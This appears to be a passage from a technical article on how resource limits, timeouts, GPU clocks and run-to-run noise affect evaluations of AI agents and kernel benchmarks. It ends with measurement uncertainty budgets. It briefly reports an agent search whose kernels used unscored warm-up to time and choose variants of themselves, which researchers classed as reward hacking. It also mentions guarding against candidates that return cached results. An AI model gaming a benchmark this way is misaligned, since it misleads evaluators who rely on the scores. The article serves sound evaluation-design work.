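| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the limits had no effect. As the limits rose to three times the specification, errors fell sharply but scores hardly changed. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

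Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so avoided errors would explain less than half of the gain even if every one had become a success. The rest came from agents doing things that the tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

Anthropic also varied the memory on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, using 227 problems with ten samples each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic gives no p-value for this difference. If the 2,270 attempts at each setting were independent and 50% to 80% of them succeeded, the standard error of the difference would be 1.2 to 1.5 points, so chance could account for much of it. Comparing the same problems at every setting reduces this error somewhat, and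 the steady rise is further evidence of a small real effect.

The main result was in the same direction for other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic did not rigorously test models from other developers.

### When a limit becomes part of the task

One Terminal-Bench task, *bn-fit-modify*, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

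Both approaches are valid, and which one succeeds depends on the memory limit. Anthropic concludes that tight limits favor lean code, generous limits favor agents that use heavy tools well, and a single score is hard to interpret without its resource settings. The limits are therefore part of what is being measured, since success with 2 gigabytes is a different quantity from success with 16.

Not every limit measures a useful skill. Adapting to a limit is part of the engineering if the agent knows about it, but otherwise the result depends largely on which approach the model happens to try first. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have treated some tight limits as defects. In version 2.1, they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, eight of them because at least one valid approach could not consistently finish within the resource limits (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

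Those repairs changed scores more than rankings. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958. A correlation that high supports a rough ordering of the agents, but it still allows neighbouring agents to swap places. The repairs also covered outdated software and unclear instructions, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of resources.

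### Choosing a floor and a ceiling

Anthropic recommends that each task specify a guaranteed resource floor and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two "fall within noise of each other". For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a ceiling of three times the specification a reasonable compromise, because that ceiling removed about two thirds of the errors without significantly changing the score.

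The reduction in errors is well supported, but the claim about scores is weaker, because the true effect can be large even when the measured difference is not statistically significant. If the p-value of 0.40 belongs to the difference of just under 2 points and comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the standard error was about 2.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one Anthropic found with no cap.

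Taken literally, the rule also favours poor experiments. With fewer runs, the noise is wider and two settings are more likely to "agree", so an evaluator who runs each setting only once could justify almost any ceiling.

An equivalence test avoids this. The evaluator decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 2 points, and accepts the ceiling only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2. If the true difference is zero and the evaluator uses the usual 90 per cent interval, the standard error must be about 0.7 points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. That would take roughly 11 times as many runs as an experiment with a standard error of 2.3 points. An evaluator who can't do that many runs can still use the ceiling, but should include the possible difference in the uncertainty.

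The calibration should also include several models, because a resource limit that doesn't affect an agent that uses few resources may affect one that installs a lot of software.

If an agent's ceiling is higher than its floor, it may have more to work with when the host is quiet than when it is busy. The agent can use the extra memory only while the host has some free, and spare processor time depends on what the neighbouring containers are doing. If the host runs short of memory, Kubernetes will probably evict a container that has exceeded its guarantee.

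### How a time limit turns speed into success

Under a wall-clock limit, which counts elapsed time, an agent loses more attempts on a slower host if it spends more of its time running code. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) divided agents' run time into text generation and tool use, and found that tool use took 54 to 73 per cent of it for every model. Suppose an attempt takes 10 seconds, 6 of them spent running code. On a host where code takes 25 per cent longer to run, the attempt takes 11.5 seconds, and the agent completes 313 attempts in an hour instead of 360.

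Fewer training steps can also make the agent prefer a different design. *Parameter Golf* (Maine, 2026), an unofficial log of one entrant's runs in an OpenAI contest, compared designs for a small language model under fixed training times. In short tests on one H100, a heavier design completed 318 steps and scored 4.77 bits per byte (lower is better), while a lighter one completed 525 steps and scored 2.18. In longer runs with much faster steps, the heavier design completed about 4,500 steps and the lighter one 7,300, and both scored 1.12 to 1.13.

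The comparison isn't controlled, because the short tests lasted about five minutes and the long runs about ten, judging by the step counts, and the heavier model exceeded the contest's size limit. Still, an agent choosing between the two models on the slow setup would have rejected a design that was competitive when given more training.

The speed of the service that runs the language model also matters because, as Anthropic notes in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a slower service completes fewer rounds of work before Terminal-Bench's deadlines. The model scored 82 per cent under the standard limits and 92.1 per cent with four-hour timeouts, about four times the usual length, and the repaired tasks of version 2.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3 to 75.3 per cent under the same changes, so the gap between the two models grew from 13.7 to 16.8 points. Because Anthropic changed the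 timeouts and the tasks together, these results don't show how much of either gain came from the extra time.

Evaluators can limit something other than time, but each alternative favours a different way of working.

| Limit on | What can still vary | Agents that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Work completed per minute | Those with a fast host or model service |
| Steps or tool calls | Amount of work in each step | Those that pack many commands into one script |
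| Tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes | Time spent running code | Those that replace reasoning with long computations |
| Computation, such as the arithmetic used in training | Elapsed time and reasoning between experiments | Those that plan at length and run few experiments |

*ProofCoder* (2026), a study of agents that verify software, used 200,000 tokens as its main limit, not counting text that the model had already processed and stored. It rejected a limit on tool calls because some of its agents work in much smaller steps than others. It also set a limit of 30 minutes per proof as a backup. Token limits are also an imperfect measure of effort, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. They also don't limit the computation used by the agent's experiments, which matters for an optimizing agent that uses few tokens to launch hours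 of GPU work.

Most evaluations combine limits, so it helps to know which one usually ends a run. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) set its time limits to at least 1.5 times what the slowest model would need to use its whole output budget. Slow hardware should therefore seldom prevent an agent from finishing, and the study reports any timeouts separately. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent ten hours and 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and stored input tokens counting one tenth, and let the agent check how much of each limit remained.

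Evaluators can estimate how much a deadline affects results without new runs. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored existing attempts under 17 shorter time limits, counting a correct answer as a failure if it arrived too late. If small changes in the limit change the ranking of agents, the outcome of the comparison depends on which limit the evaluators chose. Rescoring can't show whether an agent would have worked faster if it had known about the shorter limit.

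A time limit is still the right choice when the goal is to measure what an agent can achieve in eight hours on specified hardware. Comparing agents' skill under that limit requires hosts that run at the same speed, and using the same GPU model doesn't guarantee this.

### How large these effects are beside ordinary variation

Agents' scores also vary from run to run when the limits stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, producing 60,000 trajectories (complete records of attempts).

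For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't remove the variation. Rounding in parallel calculations can still change a word, and everything after it may then change too. In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the texts were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run put its correction in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the problem.

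Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. Anthropic's gain of 1.54 points from extra memory on SWE-bench is about as large as the usual variation from one run to the next.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so its scores should be noisier than those of SWE-bench Verified. If the tasks in the two benchmarks are about equally unpredictable, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points for a single run's score and about 5 points for the difference between two runs. Even the 6-point effect of removing the cap might then not show up in a comparison of single runs, and a difference that large could appear by chance between runs with identical limits.

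More runs would reduce this scatter, but not the effect of a memory limit that all the runs share. The host can also cause some of the scatter. Bjarnason and colleagues mention timing effects in the environment as a possible source of variation but do not separate them from the model's own randomness. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its model service slows under heavy traffic, but it has not measured the effect.

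### What Terminal-Bench specifies now

Terminal-Bench's time limits have changed greatly since its first version, when most tasks had a limit of five minutes. In September 2025, the maintainers removed a top-scoring entry by OpenBlock Labs because it had set a 30-minute limit for every task, which lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on three (Terminal-Bench, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025). The company reran its agent with the correct limits and regained first place, so the extra time had not been the reason for its lead.

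Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, gives every task eight hours. Its processor and memory limits follow Anthropic's method, which is to run the tasks with ample resources and then choose values that do not affect the results. The strongest models now rarely or never reach the time limit, which removes most of the advantage of a fast host. Claude Sonnet 5 still reached it occasionally. It used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

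The current version, 4.1, appeared in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it has the same 66 tasks and agent environments as 4.0 but more reliable grading. Artificial Analysis scores an attempt that exceeds the time limit as zero. Any change to the agents' resources requires a new major version and new runs, so results from before and after the change aren't ranked together.

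The specification still doesn't fully determine how a host enforces memory limits. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, the guide to the software that runs Terminal-Bench, each task declares a single memory figure. The person running the task can apply that figure as a guarantee, a hard limit, both or neither, while the automatic setting follows the container provider's default. Choosing both makes the guaranteed amount and the limit equal, which is how Anthropic's problems began. The generous figures in version 4.0 make it less likely that a spike in memory use will be fatal, but two laboratories can still run the same version with different enforcement.

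Small differences in how providers enforce the limits could matter near the top of the leaderboard. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, the two leading entries, from autumn 2026, scored 64.8 ± 3.1 and 61.8 ± 2.9 per cent, and the next three are within 0.3 points of each other. The ± margins reflect variation between runs and would not include any bias from how a particular provider enforces the limits.

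## Fixing the conditions or cancelling their effect

An evaluator can keep heat, clock speed and other users from distorting a comparison by holding these conditions constant, or by exposing the baseline and the candidate to the same variation so that it cancels in the speedup. A sound procedure uses both methods because neither works completely. A GPU can override the settings meant to hold conditions constant, and two kernels can respond differently to the same variation.

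### Preparing the machine

The evaluator starts by reserving the device, so that no other job competes for the chip, its memory or its power while the timer runs. The reservation can be short, because only the timed runs need the GPU to themselves. *KREX* (2026), which describes a system for sharing GPUs between kernel-writing agents, breaks down a typical 2.6-second benchmarking command. Start-up and compilation take 81 per cent of that time, the correctness check 10 per cent, and the timed runs only 8.5 per cent, or 0.22 seconds.

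Reserving the GPU for the whole command wastes most of the GPU's time. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running more than a thousand agent sessions at once at Amazon. At first, each session held its GPU while the CPU compiled code. About five requests were waiting for every GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13 per cent of the time. Moving compilation out of the reservation, along with several other changes, raised the number of kernels evaluated per hour by a factor of 3.6.

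A reservation system doesn't help if a job bypasses it. The harness in *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programming languages, therefore stops if another process holds significant memory on the GPU.

The next step is to set the clocks. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool has separate options for locking the processor and memory clocks, and both may require administrator rights. Locking the clocks removes boosting, short bursts of speed, and most of the influence of earlier workloads. But the blog post *Limit clock speed and memory speed on an Nvidia GPU* notes that these options only set an upper limit, because a GPU that gets too hot still slows down. The post recommends watching the clock during an experiment and choosing a setting that the GPU never has to reduce.

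*Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) describes probe-and-lock, an automatic way to find such a setting. The software runs a matrix multiplication for about 1.5 seconds, with a one-second warm-up, and locks the clock at the median speed it observes. It reuses that value for up to six hours. The probe is probably too short for a machine with poor cooling, such as the rented H100 that held its clock for ten seconds before slowing down.

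A lock can also fail without an error message. On NVIDIA's Jetson boards, a bandwidth manager overrides the lock and keeps setting the memory clock itself, according to *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026). Checking the locked value in the system file doesn't rule this out, so the evaluator has to check a recording of the actual clock.

The power limit should normally stay at the manufacturer's default or at the value used in production. Lowering it makes throttling more likely and, as Sinha and colleagues found, can widen the differences between GPUs. The GPU can hold a locked clock speed only if every candidate stays below the power limit at that speed.

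Pinning ties the harness to chosen CPU cores, which prevents the operating system from moving it while a candidate compiles, as it did in Wafer's test suite. The cores should belong to the CPU nearest the GPU, and no other programs should run on them. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of CPU kernels, also pins the timed process on Linux. Pinning matters even more in that benchmark because the CPU is the chip being measured.

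Giving the timing process real-time priority as well can distort the timings. By default, Linux lets real-time processes run for only 950 milliseconds of every second, so if one never pauses, Linux suspends it for about 50 milliseconds. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* reports that this limit caused false stalls of 46 to 51 milliseconds that looked just like delays from a change of clock speed.

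### Inputs, warm-up and timing

The baseline and the candidate need bit-identical inputs because the input values affect power draw. Every run must also start from the same state. One kernel in *What Irregularity Costs* fills an empty table with entries. A second launch on the same table would only search for existing entries, which is faster, so the harness supplies a new table for each launch. Lin and colleagues copy the inputs to new memory addresses before every run of SOL-ExecBench. This also makes it harder for a candidate to detect repeated inputs and return a saved result.

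Warm-up removes the effects of empty caches, idle clocks and a cold chip. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, runs a separate heavy workload to bring the chip to its sustained peak clock before timing. A standard warm-up load gives all candidates the same starting conditions, but a short candidate then runs at a clock speed set by that load. Warming up with the candidate itself avoids this.

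Warm-up also gives the candidate time that doesn't count towards its score. In one of Qu and colleagues' searches, kernels used their first call to time several variants of themselves and kept the fastest. This tuned them to the conditions at that moment. Qu and colleagues classed this as reward hacking and banned it. Removing the self-timing cut the best kernel's speedup by 6 per cent, but the search soon made up the loss.

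Each timed interval should cover several kernel launches. The harness in *What Irregularity Costs* originally timed single launches, so its readings included delays from the way the CPU waits for the GPU. The driver actively checks for completion for a brief period, then puts the waiting process to sleep, and waking it takes about 130 microseconds. This made the slowest readings for one version four times too long, although the kernel's own runtime was steady. KernelShift repeats a kernel until each sample lasts at least 10 milliseconds and uses the same number of repetitions for the baseline.

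The choice of summary statistic also matters. KernelShift reports the minimum of 50 samples. Other work on the machine can only slow a run down, so the minimum filters out interruptions. On a GPU with an unlocked clock, however, the minimum could reflect a brief rise in clock speed, so the median or mean is safer.

A pause after each candidate kernel lets the chip cool, so that a demanding kernel doesn't slow down the next one. *Kareus* (2026), which describes a system for saving energy in model training, uses a five-second pause, which brought the GPU below 32 °C on the machines in that study. With the pause, warm-up and measurement, each candidate took about 13 seconds, so 1,000 candidates would take 3.6 hours. That may be too slow for an agent's search, but a final comparison of ten candidates would take only about two minutes.

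Finally, the evaluator repeats the whole sequence in a new process, because all readings within one sequence share the same memory layout, CPU cores and starting temperature.

If the harness saves the individual readings, they often show which step failed:

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Reserve the device | A few very slow readings, or a slow period that affects every kernel |
| Set the clocks and power limit | Compute-bound kernels drift or jump between speeds while memory-bound ones stay steady |
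| Pin CPU cores | The first launches after compilation are slow, or CPU timings jump while the GPU's own time stamps don't |
| Prepare identical inputs | Speed changes with the random seed or from one harness to another |
| Warm up | The first readings show a steady trend |
| Time | The time per launch falls when more launches share an interval |
| Cool down | The result depends on which kernel ran before |
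| Repeat | A new process gives a result far outside the scatter of the previous one |

### Two published procedures for the B200

SOL-ExecBench and ThunderKittens 2.0 both measure kernels on NVIDIA's B200, but they make opposite choices at most steps.

| | SOL-ExecBench | ThunderKittens 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor clock | Locked at 1,500 MHz | Not locked |
| Warm-up | 10 runs | 500 runs |
| Timed runs | 50 in each of three trials | 100, back to back |
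| Time stamps | Around each run | Before the first run and after the last |
| Cache | Cleared before every run | Displaced by rotating the inputs |
| Between kernels | A new process | A pause of half a second |

SOL-ExecBench can use a short warm-up because it locks the GPU's clock speed. At a fixed clock speed, warm-up mainly has to load the code and finish any one-time preparation, and ten runs are usually enough. Sul and Ré let the GPU set its own clock speed, so their warm-up has to last until the power draw settles. For very short kernels, even 500 runs can finish before the initial burst of power ends.

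Both procedures are meant to make the kernel fetch its inputs from main memory, as it often must in a real program. Before every run, Lin and colleagues write zeros to 256 megabytes of memory, which pushes older data out of the B200's 128-megabyte cache. Sul and Ré found that clearing the cache explicitly makes the measured time noticeably longer, even when the time stamps exclude the clearing itself. They don't explain why, but one plausible cause is that the cache still has to write the zeros back to memory while the kernel runs. At the B200's 8 terabytes per second, writing 128 megabytes takes 16 microseconds, a large addition to a kernel that takes 55 microseconds.

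Sul and Ré instead prepare several sets of inputs that together are more than three times the size of the cache, and switch to the next set each time they launch the kernel. For two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, this requires six or seven sets, depending on the exact cache size. By the time the kernel returns to the first set, the others have displaced it from the cache.

Clearing the cache between runs also leaves the arithmetic units idle. Writing 256 megabytes takes at least 32 microseconds, so a 60-microsecond kernel would occupy the GPU for less than two thirds of the time. The idle time hardly matters at a locked clock, but on an unlocked GPU it would lower the average power draw and might let the clock rise above the speed the GPU could sustain under continuous work.

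SOL-ExecBench's procedure is suited to measuring the runtime of a single call at a fixed clock frequency with the inputs in main memory. Timing each run separately also gives 150 readings, and their scatter can reveal a problem. The benchmark's scoring depends on locking the clock, because it compares each kernel's runtime with a stored baseline time and with a physical limit calculated for a particular clock frequency. Neither comparison would be valid if the clock frequency changed.

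The ThunderKittens procedure suits measuring throughput under continuous load, such as when a model server performs the same multiplication on successive batches of data. Launching the runs back to back hides most of the delay between them and lets the GPU settle at the clock speed the kernel's power draw allows. The procedure gives only one number per sequence, so the evaluator has to repeat the sequence to see how much the results vary. It also poorly predicts the performance of a kernel that a service calls once every few seconds.

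### Clocks in other agent evaluations

Locking the GPU clock is not standard practice in 2026 evaluations of kernel-writing agents. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of agents that optimize kernels for NVIDIA's H200 and B200, reports only ratios because the GPU clocks were unlocked. Its harness runs all versions back to back on one GPU with identical inputs and takes the median of 120 readings. The 32-megabyte buffer it uses to clear the cache looks too small for the B200, whose cache is four times that size.

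*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on AMD's MI300X with 10 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs, but its description of the timing doesn't give a clock setting. Ten warm-up runs of a short kernel are too few for an unlocked clock to settle. The harness also times the original kernel before the agent starts and the new one after it finishes, up to an hour later, when the GPU may be in a different state.

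Bias from measurement order matters most when gains are small. On AgentKernelArena's 148 tasks in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, four of the eight agent configurations had average speedups of 1.10× or less. These averages had a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02 across three repetitions of the benchmark, so random clock changes had largely averaged out. But repetition would not remove an advantage that always went to the later measurement. The results contain no evidence of such an advantage, though the benchmark was not designed in a way that would reveal one.

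Some differences between agents are too large for a 10 or 20 per cent difference in GPU clock speed to explain. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent session its own NVIDIA B300 and compared the resulting programs with a calculated speed limit for the original algorithm. Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 2.0 times that limit, partly by changing the algorithm, while the best open-weight model averaged 0.32 times.

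### Are locked clocks representative?

A common objection to locking clocks is that most production systems don't lock them. Suppose kernels A and B do the same job. A is compute-bound and takes 60 microseconds at 1,500 MHz, while B is memory-bound and takes 55 microseconds at any clock speed. With the clock locked at 1,500 MHz, B is faster. At 1,900 MHz, A takes 60 × 1,500/1,900, or about 47 microseconds, so A is faster. The two are equally fast at 1,636 MHz, so the better choice depends on whether the production GPUs run above or below that speed.

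The objection is correct for these two kernels, but the effect is limited. Raising the clock from 1,500 to 1,900 MHz makes a purely compute-bound kernel 1.27 times as fast and doesn't speed up a purely memory-bound one. If both kernels run at the same clock, this change can't reverse a lead of more than 27 per cent.

Most real kernels are somewhere between the two extremes. Qu and colleagues developed theirs on B200s with unlocked clocks, which rose to about 1,965 MHz, and then submitted them to SOL-ExecBench's official site. The average speedup over the benchmark's stored baseline was 5.30 on their own machines, but 4.47 in the official timings of the same kernels, which covered 209 of the 235 problems. The higher figure compares a baseline timed at the official clock with candidates timed at a faster one. The local average was 1.19 times the official one, while the local clock was up to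 1.31 times as fast. The ratio of local to official speedup also varied by kernel, so applying one correction to all of them could rank some incorrectly.

Profilers can introduce the same mismatch into an agent's search. By default, NVIDIA's kernel profiler, Nsight Compute, locks a GB200's clock at 1.09 GHz, although the GPU can boost to 2.06 GHz. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that kernels ran 1.82 to 1.84 times slower as a result. In one kernel, a first-level cache worked at 85.8 per cent of its maximum rate at the low clock but only 66.7 per cent at the high one, because a faster processor spends more of its cycles waiting for memory. An agent that saw only the first figure might try to relieve a bottleneck that hardly exists in production. Turning off the profiler's clock control brought its timings within 3 per cent of those in normal use.

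Locking the clock can also favor a power-hungry kernel that is faster than the alternatives at the locked clock but may be slower in production, where its power draw forces the clock down. In the earlier example with three measurands, an agent rewarded for performance at a fixed clock chose the wrong kernel for this reason.

A locked clock is still the best choice for most of an agent's search, because the agent usually needs to know whether its last edit helped, and steady readings can show this in few runs. The evaluator can then time the final candidates at a second locked clock, close to the speed that production machines sustain, and again with the clock unlocked under continuous load. If the ranking changes between the two locked clocks, the kernels differ in how much they depend on memory. A change that appears only when the clock is unlocked is probably due to power draw.

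### Letting conditions vary and cancelling them

Alternating the baseline and the candidate on one host cancels the effect of conditions that change slowly. Suppose both versions are equally fast, but the GPU is heating up and each run takes 1 per cent longer than the one before. If the harness runs the baseline twice and then the candidate twice, the candidate looks 2 per cent slower. Strict alternation reduces the error to 1 per cent. The order baseline, candidate, candidate, baseline removes the error because both versions then have the same average position in the sequence.

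Randomizing the order also protects against patterns that the evaluator did not foresee, such as a neighbouring job that starts every minute. The harness in *What Irregularity Costs* alternates the versions and changes which one starts each round, because the clock speed once rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz during a single session. If each version had finished all its runs before the next began, the last one could have looked up to 1.8 times as fast from the clock change alone. The harness also compares the first and second halves of each version's readings to check that the alternation worked.

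Pairing reduces noise only if the two runs in a pair share the same disturbances. If the logarithm of each runtime has standard deviation σ, and the two have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference d is

Var(d) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If σ is 2 per cent and the correlation is 0.9, the difference measured from a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.9 per cent. With no correlation, the standard deviation is 2.8 per cent, the same as for two unrelated runs.

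Pairing failed in this way in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026). The agents were writing kernels for RNGD, an AI accelerator made by FuriosaAI, and could reach the accelerator only through a shared job scheduler. For each test, their software submitted the candidate and the current best version as separate jobs one second apart, in alternating order. It accepted the candidate if the average advantage over 11 pairs was at least 1.64 standard errors.

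Across 1,354 pairs, the correlation within pairs was −0.001. The scheduler didn't report which device ran each job, and the two jobs ran at the same time in only 35 per cent of the pairs that Chun could check. Repeating the comparison still averaged out some noise, but pairing the jobs didn't help. The threshold for accepting a change was also too low for the small number of pairs in each test. Chun estimates that a single test accepts a change with no real gain 7 to 9 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5.

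Running both versions of a program in one job on one device makes it much more likely that the same disturbances will affect both. Duet benchmarking runs them at the same time so that any disturbance affects both. This works for CPU programs on separate cores, but two kernels on one GPU would compete for its resources.

Alternating short runs can hide the slowdown caused by higher power draw, just as locking the clock does. The GPU's controller reacts too slowly to adjust the clock for each launch, so if a candidate alternates every 60 microseconds with a baseline that draws less power, both run at a clock speed that reflects their average power draw. The candidate then runs faster than it would alone, and the baseline runs slower. Alternating blocks of several seconds, each with its own warm-up, lets each version run at its own clock speed.

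An evaluator who wants an average over a fleet has to sample many hosts, and pairing helps there too. Suppose the standard deviation across hosts is 3 per cent for speed but only 0.5 per cent for the speedup. Testing the baseline on ten hosts and the candidate on ten others gives a standard error of 1.3 per cent for the difference. Testing both versions on the same ten hosts reduces it to 0.16 per cent, apart from the noise between runs.

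### Replacing time with cycles or instructions

A more radical way to remove physical conditions is to run the program in a simulator instead of timing it on real hardware. The simulator calculates how many clock cycles the program would take on a model of a processor. With the same settings it gives the same answer on any host, so a language model can't score better because the server was less busy during its test. PIE, a dataset from 2023, is an early example from research on AI code optimization. It pairs C++ solutions to programming-contest problems with faster versions, and measures the programs in gem5, a simulator of processors and their memory systems.

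Simulation of this kind also leaves out heat, power limits and other users, whose effects an evaluator may want to measure. For example, it can't show that a kernel makes the processor lower its clock speed. Simulating a program takes far longer than running it, and processor makers often don't publish enough detail for an exact model. An agent could also exploit a simplification in the simulator, much as Thompson's circuit exploited the physics of its chip. Simulated results can be repeatable and still biased, since Mytkowicz and colleagues found that memory layout changed speedups on a simulated processor too.

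Chun's agents initially relied on a similar shortcut, the number of cycles the compiler planned for each kernel. This number reflected large design changes but predicted small gains poorly. Four candidates predicted to gain 6.7 to 14 per cent gained at most 2.7 per cent on the device. The 18 changes the agents adopted took 1.75 to 2.38 times as long to run as planned. The agents eventually used the planned cycles only to reject weak candidates before using scarce device time.

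Counting the instructions a program executes takes less computation than simulating the program. Most CPUs can count them in hardware, and the count barely changes when the same program runs again on the same input. But some instructions take much longer than others. A loop that adds up numbers stored next to each other executes about as many instructions as one that collects them from scattered addresses, yet the scattered version can take many times longer because it keeps waiting for memory. An agent rewarded for using fewer instructions could therefore make a program slower.

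Instruction counts are useful for checking a timing. If a candidate seems 3 per cent faster but executes the same instructions and moves the same amount of data as before, the evaluator should suspect a change in memory layout or physical conditions.

### When the user cannot lock the clock

Customers who rent GPUs often don't have permission to lock the clock speed, but they can still test whether a candidate is faster than the baseline. They can rent a whole GPU, pin the harness to fixed CPU cores and run both versions in one session, in randomly ordered blocks of several seconds. They can usually still read the clock speed and should record it for every block. Repeating the comparison on several rented hosts shows whether the gain depends on the machine. This measures the speedup under the provider's conditions, which is probably more useful than a result at a locked clock to someone who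 will run the kernel on the same service.

Reporting an absolute runtime, comparing with a stored baseline or entering a leaderboard requires a machine with a known clock speed. The user can still search on machines with unlocked clocks and submit the best candidates to a service that locks the clocks, as Qu and colleagues did. They had to estimate which kernels would run fast on that service, and the estimate could be wrong when a design changed a lot. It is safer to also time the baseline on the rented machine and submit several finalists with different balances of arithmetic and memory traffic.

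## Calculating the uncertainty that remains

An evaluator who has locked the clock, pinned the harness and alternated the runs still can't be sure that a measured gain of 3 per cent is real. The clock may have drifted slightly, and the test inputs may favour one version. An uncertainty budget is the standard way to calculate the combined effect such problems could have. It is a table that lists each source of uncertainty, its size and its effect on the result, and gives the combined total. The method comes from the GUM, published as JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which sets out eight steps, from writing a formula for the result to reporting it with its uncertainty.

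### The measurement model

Suppose a harness timed a baseline at 103 microseconds on one GPU and a candidate at 100 microseconds on another GPU of the same model. The speedup is 1.03. The evaluator starts by writing the result as a function of everything that could noticeably change it:

S = (t_b / t_k) × (1 + δ_clock + δ_temperature + δ_inputs + δ_device + δ_CPU)

The measured runtimes of the baseline and the candidate are t_b and t_k. Each δ is the fractional correction for one way the runs may have differed from each other or from the conditions in the definition of the measurand. The best estimate of every δ here is zero, but the model includes them because their uncertainties are not zero.

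If the evaluator knows that an effect is not zero, JCGM recommends correcting the result for it and including only the uncertainty of the correction. For example, a recording may show that the candidate ran at a clock speed 10 MHz higher than the baseline. If the evaluator widened the uncertainty instead of correcting the result, the reported speedup would still be too high.

iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Uncertainty of measurement* describes a 2021 part of the guide on building such models. It recommends starting with the measurand, then modelling the principle of the measurement, and finally adding the disturbances. The measurand comes first because it determines which conditions count as disturbances.

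### Estimating each uncertainty

A Type A evaluation calculates uncertainty from the statistics of repeated measurements. If n independent readings have a standard deviation of s, their mean has a standard uncertainty of s/√n. Suppose the harness runs each version 25 times, and the 25 speedups have a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent. The standard uncertainty of their mean is then 2.5/√25, or 0.5 per cent.

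This formula is wrong if the readings depend on one another, as they do while a chip is warming up. Short kernels need many more readings than long ones. *KREX* reports that for kernels under 0.1 milliseconds, even on a GPU running no other jobs, one repeat in 20 was at least 12.1 per cent slower than the reference timing on NVIDIA's H20 and 7.6 per cent slower on AMD's MI308X. If the H20 ratios follow a normal distribution centred on 1, their standard deviation is about 7 per cent, and reducing the standard error of the mean to 0.5 per cent would take more than 200 independent repeats.

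Timings may not follow a normal distribution. *Rigel* (2026), a study of Apple's M4 Max GPU, found that short kernels run at either a low or a high clock speed, depending on whether they finish before the clock has risen. If half of the runs take 100 microseconds and half take 130, the mean is 115 microseconds, but no run takes 115 microseconds. More repeats would make the mean more precise but no more useful.

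A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a manufacturer's specification, earlier experiments or general knowledge of the equipment. This information often comes as a range, which the evaluator converts into a standard deviation by assuming how likely the values within it are. JCGM gives these conversions for a range of ±a:

| What the evaluator knows | Standard uncertainty | For a range of ±2% |
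|---|---|---|
| The value lies in the range with 95% probability (normal distribution) | a / 1.96 | 1.0% |
| The value is certainly in the range, and all values are equally likely | a / √3 | 1.2% |
| The value is certainly in the range, and the middle is more likely (triangular distribution) | a / √6 | 0.8% |
| There is an even chance that the value lies in the range (normal distribution) | 1.48 a | 3.0% |

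One input can have several sources of uncertainty. In *Towards Accurate MHz Core Loss Measurements* (2026), a study of magnetic components for power electronics, the oscilloscope contributed an uncertainty of ±1 per cent to the voltage reading and the probe contributed ±2.2 per cent. If all values within each range are equally likely, the standard uncertainties are 0.6 and 1.3 per cent, which combine to 1.4 per cent.

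A Type B evaluation can be as good as a Type A one, because a standard deviation calculated from repeated readings is itself uncertain. According to JCGM, that uncertainty is about 24 per cent for ten readings and 10 per cent for 50. Either type can apply to random or systematic error. For example, an evaluator can measure the effect of a systematic delay by repeated experiments, which is Type A, or take the size of random noise from a data sheet, which is Type B.

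### A worked budget for a speedup

All values in this budget are invented. The last column is the standard uncertainty multiplied by the sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes per unit change in the input.

| Source | What the evaluator knows | Type | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The two runs' clocks differed by at most 13 MHz | B | 7.5 MHz | 0.04% per MHz | 0.3% |
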